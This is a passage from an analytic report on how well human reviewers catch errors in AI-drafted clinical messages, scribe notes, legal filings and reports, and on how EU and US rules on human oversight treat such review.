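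In one published example, a physician made a substantive edit to a draft for a patient with stomach flu who was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which can take up to three weeks. The physician told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Review is supposed to produce this kind of correction, but the example doesn't show how often it does.

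Most drafts in live use need some editing. In one American pilot covered by Hu and colleagues, staff used 17.5% of the drafts at first and 35.8% later, but they used only 2.6% with little or no change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. These edits suggest that clinicians read the drafts they use. They don't show that clinicians find the errors, because the physicians in the planted-error experiment also edited their drafts and still missed two thirds of the flawed ones.

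### What the Dartmouth study measured

No physician in the Dartmouth study of patient messages, which the researchers presented in July 2026, reviewed an AI draft before it went to a patient. The study could be mistaken for a far larger record of review because Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* calls it the first large-scale study of a portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies, and says the team analysed 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. According to the research paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), those conversations paired patients' messages with replies from clinicians, and the hospital did not allow the researchers' models to answer live messages.

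The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models. For testing, they built sets of 100 to 300 messages and had language models draft replies. Another language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply. It looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft, then counted what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by about a quarter. With the best commercial model, a clinician would have to delete about 80% of the draft and add about 57% of the final reply. But using one clinician's reply as the draft for another also reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians answer the same message in very different ways, so a draft can differ greatly from a clinician's reply without being wrong.

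The more useful results concern what the drafts contained:

| Share of replies that included | Clinicians | Models without special adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The draft in the warfarin case has the same faults, since it diagnoses arthritis and recommends a medicine without asking what else the patient takes. The gap between clinicians and models in asking questions may be somewhat exaggerated, because some of the clinicians were paid experts who had a list of recommended themes, including such questions, when they wrote their replies. The researchers' training method raised the models' rates to 29% for questions about symptoms and 20% for questions about medicines. A clinic could therefore reduce such omissions before any filter or reviewer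 sees the draft.

Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while getting used to the medicine. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who had read the AI reply first might not have thought to ask.

### An invented procedure in a discharge note

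Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, observed physicians reviewing drafts that contained a model's own mistakes. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first unaided and then, after an hour's break, by editing drafts from a language model. They worked in a copy of the hospital's record system, so no patient's care depended on the notes.

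An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that staff had not applied. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in.

This evidence is encouraging but very limited. Five out of six is compatible with a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%, and all six physicians were tested on the same error. They also had an advantage that a physician opening a draft at the end of a shift does not have, because they had written their own note on the same patient shortly before. This is similar to the remedy of having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer.

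The omissions are harder to interpret because physicians who wrote notes on those six cases without the model left out the same item 21 times out of 36. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing details were probably minor. Another implication is that a reviewer who wouldn't have thought to include a detail is unlikely to notice that the model left it out. The audit checked whether physicians corrected the invention but not whether they restored the missing items.

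The reviewers' edits removed one serious falsehood but slightly lowered the notes' average ratings for completeness and correctness. Three other physicians, who did not know which notes were which, rated the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and 4.45 for correctness, compared with 4.23 and 4.38 for the edited versions. The edited notes were more concise. Both versions scored higher for completeness and correctness than the notes physicians wrote without the model.

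Besides review, the hospital used ordinary software to insert standard advice for the patient after the model had written a draft, so the model couldn't leave it out.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from a study of an older technology, in which physicians did only a small part of the correcting. They therefore don't show that physicians could achieve the same reduction by checking AI drafts, which would be the strongest result in favour of human review.

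*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
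|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The transcriptionists were professionals who compared the text with a recording. The physicians had to rely on memory, often the next day, since the median time between receiving the text and signing it was more than 23 hours.

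The physicians' figure of about half is more relevant to AI drafts, because few organisations employ a professional corrector between the model and the reviewer. It may understate what physicians could do with raw text, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. But a physician facing 468 errors instead of 41 would have had far more to correct in the same working day.

Some of these notes are good evidence of skipped or very hasty review. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a marker of question marks and a blank for the physician to fill in. Physicians signed 16 notes with the marker still there, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Spotting the marker takes no medical knowledge, and a rule-based check could have stopped all 16 notes by blocking signatures while a marker remained.

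Reviewers can miss other errors even when they read attentively. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and the transcriptionist and the physician both missed the omission, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours regardless of pain. The sentence still looked complete, and a filter that checked the dose and interval against a limit could also have passed it.

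### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe to produce 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and found that 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft added an instruction that was not part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

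The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the assessed drafts, seven or eight unedited notes would have entered patients' records with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because physicians may have left notes unedited when they found nothing wrong. Taylor and colleagues did not compare the editing data with the error assessments note by note, so we can't tell from the study whether this was the case.

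The 5.3% figure may also be too low. The physicians who assessed the drafts are the same people whose review is in question, so the count excludes any errors they didn't notice. They were volunteers and early adopters, so they may have been more forgiving of the technology than their colleagues.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found errors about as often as the Davis physicians, who reported at least one problem of any severity in 32% of the drafts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. An outside clinician checked 12 of the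 findings and confirmed them all.

Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one recording, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. A clinician may easily skim past such a section because most notes have one. A rule-based check could flag it, since the booking system records which appointments are by telephone.

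These figures describe drafts before review, and they depend heavily on how strict the count is. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the same model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Clinics therefore can't reliably compare error rates from different studies without checking how each one counted. The close match with the Davis pilot may be partly a coincidence, although the omission rates are also similar, at 18% of notes in the pilot and 15.4% in the Fox study. The lead author's address is at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, but the researchers published their prompts and findings so others can repeat the count.

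Notes that clinicians write themselves contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor, which had an interest in the result. It found invented content in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and in 20% of physicians' own notes on the same consultations.

### Whether clinicians edit less over time

If clinicians come to trust an AI scribe, they may check its notes less carefully, as reviewers of AI-written code appear to have done over several months. The existing records of clinical drafts cover too short a period to show whether this happens.

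The closest data come from three hospitals in Taiwan, where a language model drafts the notes that nurses hand over between shifts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports the share of drafts that nurses revised each month from October to December 2024. At one hospital, it rose from 51% to about 62% on day shifts and fell from 80% to about 60% on night shifts. At another, it stayed between 69% and 79% across all shifts. The share did not generally decline, but three months is a short period, and a revision could be anything from a punctuation change to the correction of a wrong drug.

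Differences between people are clearer than changes over time. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, and that a small group edited very little. An organisation that looks only at its average could overlook a few people who sign almost every draft unchanged.

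Light editing alone doesn't prove carelessness. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use a scribe only for the sections where they consider it reliable, which leaves them less to correct. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274, and for a typical note they deleted nothing. They evidently filled in a lot of missing material. The small number of deletions could mean that the scribe wrote little that was false, or that clinicians were better at adding what they remembered than at removing what was wrong.

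To find out whether its reviewers are becoming less careful, a clinic would need to follow the same clinicians for a year or more and measure errors in a sample of signed notes. If clinicians edited less but errors did not rise, the drafts would have improved or the clinicians would have stopped making needless changes. Rising errors alongside less editing would suggest weaker review.

### Cases in which nobody checked

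Published failures show that something can go wrong and sometimes how. They are especially useful for telling whether reviewers missed an error or never looked for it. Training people to spot mistakes helps only the reviewers who looked. If reviewers aren't looking, an organisation has to make checking unavoidable or give them time for it.

Invented citations in court filings are the best-documented kind of failure. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 700 entries by the end of 2025 and was growing quickly. Many entries concern people who represented themselves and had no colleague or firm to check their work.

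The law firm Butler Snow required its lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research and had warned them about invented citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, a partner at the firm asked ChatGPT for supporting cases anyway and added them to two motions without looking them up. Colleagues whose names were on the motions didn't check the additions either, although lawyers have a duty to verify what they file. The opposing lawyers discovered the invented citations. In July 2025, the judge publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers and removed them from the case, but did not punish the firm.

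The firm's safeguard relied on the lawyer it was meant to restrain, since a lawyer who ignores the approval rule also avoids any check that follows from it. Several people could have caught the error in minutes, but each apparently assumed that someone else had checked. It would be more robust to run every citation in every filing through a legal database, whether or not anyone admits to using AI. This would reliably catch cases that don't exist.

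At the American health insurer Cigna, human review seems to have been a formality. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor had to approve the refusal. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former company doctors said they approved refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

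At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for nearly 50 doctors. The doctors could handle that volume only by not reading the claims. In terms of Naito's inequality, the load far exceeded the reviewers' capacity, and the time spent on each claim fell until the two matched.

Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not use AI. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it can't prevent anyone from getting care. Cigna seems right that the software isn't AI, because comparing a claim with a list is a rule-based check. But the doctor's approval was supposed to catch cases the list got wrong, and a doctor who doesn't open the file can't do that. Patients sued in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims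 and allowed others to proceed. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Cases in which a review missed the error

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report examined a computer system that penalises people who fail to meet the conditions of their unemployment benefits. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version removed the false references and disclosed that the team had used a language model from OpenAI.

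The report had passed through Deloitte's own process and then the department that commissioned and published it. Public accounts don't establish whether anyone at either organisation compared the references with their sources. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw a book attributed to a colleague that he knew she had not written. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look the book up, and a well-formatted reference gives no reason to do so.

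The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but it's a weak defence of the review process. If the conclusions didn't depend on the references, the reviewers had little reason to read them, which helps explain how the references passed review.

Academic peer review also misses invented references. According to an analysis cited by Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, leading conferences on machine learning and computer security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Unlike the court database, this analysis gives a rate. But it covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many papers with invented references the reviewers rejected.

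Here reviewers generally read the papers, but their main task was to judge the research. Checking that 50 references exist is tedious and rarely affects the decision. The failure had more to do with the scope of the reviewers' task than with inattention, so asking them to be more careful would be a poor remedy. Software can look up references before a paper reaches a reviewer, so that a person needs to check only the ones it can't find.

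Some of the reviewing may not have been human either. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. An organisation that counts completed reviews would record these as human checks.

### Failures that stay private

The published cases are a biased sample, because errors that reviewers catch before delivery rarely become public. If a partner deletes an invented case from a draft motion, the court never hears about it. In Song's study, five physicians removed the invented splint, but in ordinary practice nobody would have recorded the correction.

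The number of public failures depends on four quantities:

public failures = N × p × (1 − c) × d

N is the number of outputs, p is the base rate of violations, c is the share of violations that all the checks together catch, and d is the share of delivered violations that someone later discovers and makes public. Two invented professions, each with a million outputs of which 1% break a rule, could produce the same number of public failures with very different checks:

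| | Profession A | Profession B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught before delivery | 9,000 (90%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Delivered | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Discovered and made public | 100 (10%) | 100 (2%) |

Profession B delivers five times as many violations but looks no worse in the news. The share of violations that becomes known probably varies widely between fields. In court, the other side is paid to find mistakes, anyone can look up a citation, and the judge's decision is usually public. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin and doesn't bleed will never learn that the advice was dangerous. If she does bleed, her doctors may not connect it with the advice. Law may have the longest list of failures partly because its failures are the easiest to find.

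A growing list is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that more people use AI, that checks have become worse, or that judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for invented citations. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of how many filings involved AI.

An organisation's internal records can mislead it in a similar way. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, which are only some of their errors. When the clinic's physicians catch a third of the 40 violations in 1,000 drafts, the clinic records about 13 errors and sends out 27. If they become less careful and catch only a tenth, it records 4 and sends out 36. A manager who saw recorded errors fall from 13 to 4 might conclude that the model had improved.

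Researchers in Groningen and Seoul compared drafts with the final versions to see what clinicians had changed. Many clinics already have the data to do the same. Each month, a clinic could compare a few hundred pairs and have a second physician mark which changes corrected an error. That physician would also need to check a sample of the unchanged drafts against the chart, because comparing versions doesn't reveal errors that nobody caught.

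## What regulators require of review

None of the main rules on human review in the EU or the United States sets a minimum share of violations that reviewers must catch. Some only require that there be a reviewer. Others set conditions on the reviewer's skill, authority or access to the facts. A few take missed errors into account, usually after someone has found one. An organisation can therefore comply with most of these rules without knowing how many violations its reviewers miss.

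### Rules that require a reader

The rule closest to the warfarin case is a California law, AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can omit the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, but not if only a filter has approved it, however accurate the filter is.

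The law sets no standard for how carefully a physician must read a draft, so skimming the ibuprofen reply for five seconds satisfies it just as opening the chart does. If physicians miss about two thirds of flawed drafts, as they did in the planted-error experiment, the exemption lets many messages with errors go out without the notice, which might have prompted a patient to ask a pharmacist.

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, also requires reviewers to be qualified. Under its Rule 2210, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which firms must supervise under Rule 3110 but need not approve in advance.

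This distinction suits mass mailings better than AI drafting. One newsletter to 10,000 clients needs approval, but if a model writes 10,000 genuinely different letters, each to one client, they may all count as correspondence. If the model wrongly describes a bond fund as risk-free, the error could appear in thousands of letters that no principal reads before they are sent.

FINRA lets firms choose how to review correspondence according to risk. Its 2007 guidance on electronic communications, Regulatory Notice 07-59, accepts random sampling and searches for suspicious words, and notes that no regulation prescribes a minimum percentage to review. A firm can therefore use a filter to select which letters a person reads, and any violation the filter misses goes out without human review. The firm remains responsible for what the letters contain, whether a person or a model wrote them.

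### When a human decision counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal has such effects, but a reply about a sore knee probably doesn't. The rule raises the question of whether a person who nearly always follows the machine is really making the decision.

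The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

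The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the details. A human decision at the end would have left the applicant with nobody who could tell her what had gone wrong.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that any human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

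This still leaves open what a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human. A commentary on Mondaq argues that the person must really reflect and deliberate. European data protection authorities took a similar view in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The rate at which staff follow a system's recommendations is useful evidence of whether they review them properly, but it isn't enough on its own. If 4% of the recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of the total, and a reviewer who never reads them would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know what happened to the wrong recommendations.

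Article 22 also has exceptions that let an organisation leave a decision entirely to a machine if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards permits it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This review happens after the decision is delivered, so it can correct only the errors that someone notices and challenges.

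### Skill, authority and access to the facts

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for reviewers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that drafts investment summaries or contract clauses would probably not be high-risk.

The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. However, in the prescribing experiment, awareness did little to protect the students when the alerts failed.

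Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have separate duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but can organise their own resources as they choose. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, although the article doesn't mention time or set a maximum workload. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include the outputs, deployers could use them to help measure their reviewers' catch rate, but Article 26 doesn't require them to measure it.

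*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, because design and context also cause the bias. The criticism is persuasive when applied to workload, since a vendor can warn a hospital about automation bias, but only the hospital decides whether a physician has thirty seconds or three minutes to review each draft.

Article 14 bars deployers of remote identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can therefore block an error, and a second reviewer helps most under this arrangement. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses, which are probably the main ones, if the law treats it as disproportionate.

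California's law on insurance denials, SB 1120, is more specific. Since January 2025, health insurers may not let AI, an algorithm or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law covers simple rule-based checks as well as AI. Former Cigna doctors described refusing claims without opening the file, which could hardly meet this requirement if medical necessity was at issue.

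The law does not stop software from approving care, which sensibly reserves reviewers' time for decisions that could deny a patient treatment. But the law sets no minimum time for reviewing each file, and a doctor can open a file and read it badly.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets several criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that someone making an urgent decision may not have time for such a review. The agency has since revised the guidance, but the criterion is set by the statute.

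To pass the FDA's test, a product must let a clinician check its recommendation. The test doesn't cover whether clinicians do check or how often they find mistakes, so a product that shows its sources could pass even if nobody opens them. A filter doesn't count as a substitute for the clinician's review, and one that warns clinicians about drug interactions may have to pass the same test to avoid regulation.

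### What the 2026 postponement changes

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat this as a broad pause in European AI regulation.

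Some systems will also become subject to the duties later than those dates. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, other units of the same type and model can go on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. So a hospital could buy a drafting tool in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 14. For some products, such as medical devices, the European Commission can limit the oversight requirements where existing product law protects people equally well.

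The same amendment weakened a training duty that applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change makes little difference to catching errors, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong. But it moves the law further from requiring tests of what reviewers can do.

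### Rules that look at errors

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing to a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. An invented case is strong evidence that nobody made a reasonable inquiry, since looking up a citation takes minutes. The lawyer may use a filter to check citations but remains responsible for whatever it misses.

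Even here, the court judges the lawyer's inquiry, not the share of errors the lawyer catches. It usually sees only the errors that an opponent or judge found. A firm that produced few invented citations could miss half of them and still comply for years without penalty if nobody checked.

Some rules require organisations to measure their software. SB 1120 requires insurers to periodically review their tools' performance and outcomes and revise the tools to improve accuracy. Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against thresholds chosen in advance and declare their accuracy. These duties could produce useful figures on how well filters perform. However, the organisation or provider chooses the threshold, and the duties don't require the same measurement of the people who review the outputs.

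The Digital Omnibus comes closest to judging a filter by its results, in its bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. From December 2026, providers may not sell a system that can foreseeably produce such material unless it has adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists filters among these safeguards and counts them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. It gives no figure for "sufficiently". The bans cover none of the domain constraints in medicine, finance or law, but they show that legislators can ask for evidence that a filter works.

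| Rule | What it tests | Treatment of an automatic filter |
|---|---|---|
| California, AI messages to patients | Whether a licensed or certified provider read the message | Can't replace the reader or remove the notice |
| FINRA, communications | Prior approval by a qualified person for mass messages, reasonable supervision for others | Can select correspondence for review, but can't replace required approval |
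| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person had real influence on the decision | Doesn't make the decision human |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewers' skill, authority and support | Can assist the overseer, but can't replace one |
| California, insurance denials | Whether a competent professional considered the patient's case | Can't deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds |
| FDA, decision support | Whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation | Doesn't replace the clinician's own review |
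| Federal court filings, Rule 11 | Whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry | Can help, but the lawyer remains responsible |

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requirements like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the staff who operate it.

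Green would require agencies to justify a system before using it. They would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve the system.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong for some domain constraints. Much of his evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the decision-maker cannot look up the right answer, whereas a reviewer can look up a citation or compare a figure with a table. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught most of the wrong digits. But they missed most of the figures that broke a printed rule, and physicians missed most flawed replies to patients. Green's pessimism is therefore justified for many of the errors that organisations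 most need people to catch.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to test because it requires knowing which systems an agency would have rejected without a reviewer. SCHUFA's defence at least shows how the mechanism can work, since the credit company pointed to its partners' decisions while withholding the details of its own scoring.

Requiring evidence before use seems practical. In the experiment with drafted replies, 20 physicians each read 18 messages, for a total of 360 readings. At three minutes per message, a clinic could repeat it with 18 hours of physicians' time. Four planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they could show that a clinic's catch rate is closer to a third than to nine tenths. The clinic would have to repeat the test after major changes to the model, and the test would probably overstate the catch rate because errors are rarer in daily work.

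### What review can do besides catching errors

Others defend human review even if it catches few errors. They argue that it makes a named person accountable for the decision and lets people challenge the decision in front of someone with the power to change it. Reviewers may also know local facts that the system lacks.

The German case shows that naming a responsible person is not enough for accountability. Someone at the lender could have signed the refusal without being able to explain the score. A reviewer can answer for a decision only if they have the information behind it and the power to change it.

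A right to contest decisions works well when people know that a decision has gone against them. A rejected borrower can ask for a human to look again, and an insured patient can appeal a denial. The patient who receives the ibuprofen advice has no reason to contest it, because the reply looks helpful and she doesn't know what it omits. A check before delivery protects people from errors like this much better than a right to complain does.

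The Dutch physician's correction about the stool sample shows that reviewers' local knowledge can help, but nobody has measured how often it does. An organisation can't assume that reviewers apply this knowledge if they don't have time to.

These benefits are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they aren't evidence that review enforces a rule. A bank could justify having reviewers because they hear appeals, while relying on a filter or a simpler product to keep the violation rate down.

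### Repairing oversight through institutional design

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he borrows principles from democratic government, which has long had to plan for fallible officials. These principles include requiring officials to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, having them decide collectively and keeping the process transparent.

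Laux supports these principles mainly with democratic theory, not with trials of AI reviewers, so their effect on catch rates is uncertain. When individual readers miss most violations, deciding collectively by majority vote catches even fewer, while giving each reader a veto catches more. Limited mandates have the same advantages and drawbacks as rotating reviewers.

Gaube and colleagues developed their oversight framework from discussions at a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a stricter test than any in the table above. They also argue that oversight usually needs several layers:

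- **Real-time oversight** corrects individual outputs. In the clinic, this is the physician reading a draft.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. Someone might notice that drafts often omit questions about medicines and connect the filter to the medication list.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining of the model.

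Systemic oversight has a clear advantage for repeated errors, because fixing the cause of a faulty ibuprofen draft protects everyone who would have received a similar reply, not just the one patient whose draft a physician corrects. But whoever fixes the cause must first learn about the error, so this oversight still depends on physicians' corrections, planted tests or later audits.

The framework is a proposal, and its creators acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They also cite Green's point that people may be unable to do some kinds of oversight. Both Green and the framework require organisations to show that oversight works, but Green would demand the evidence before a system is approved, while the framework focuses on how to design and evaluate the oversight.

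### Blame without control

A reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

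Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer, which also help decide when it is fair to blame the overseer. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. The physician in the warfarin case has the power to change the draft. But if the software doesn't show the medication list and the clinic allows 30 seconds per message, the physician may lack the knowledge, and the clinic is largely responsible for that.

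One argument for professional liability is that it makes people careful. A lawyer who may face a public reprimand has a strong reason to look up citations, and a physician who may lose a malpractice case has a reason to open the chart. Removing personal responsibility could make approval even more of a formality. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how likely someone is to discover an error.

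Suppose a model breaks a rule in 40 of every 1,000 drafts, and three extra minutes of care per draft would raise the reviewer's catch rate from a third to a half. The extra care would prevent about seven violations. How much liability it would spare the reviewer depends on how many delivered violations come to light:

| Share of delivered violations discovered | Extra reading needed to avoid one discovered violation |
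|---|---|
| 2%, perhaps in a clinic | 7,500 drafts, or 375 hours |
| 50%, perhaps in court | 300 drafts, or 15 hours |

These discovery rates are hypothetical, but the difference between them is plausible, because opposing lawyers look for mistakes and most patients can't. So liability is probably a much weaker incentive in a clinic than in court. Even in court it isn't enough, since courts have issued hundreds of decisions about invented citations, though nobody knows how many more there would be without liability.

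Liability may also lead reviewers to reject more drafts, including good ones, since this is the easiest response if they are punished for approving a bad draft but not for rejecting a good one. Liability improves their judgement only if it leads them to seek more information and they have the time and access to do so.

Liability would create a better incentive if the organisation shared it, because the organisation controls the workload, the software and the information on the screen. FINRA's rules already hold the firm responsible for its communications, and California's insurance law places its duties on the insurer. A physician who ignores an obvious warning should still be liable. But when a clinic gives its physicians too little time to open the chart, penalising the physician doesn't fix the main cause of the error.
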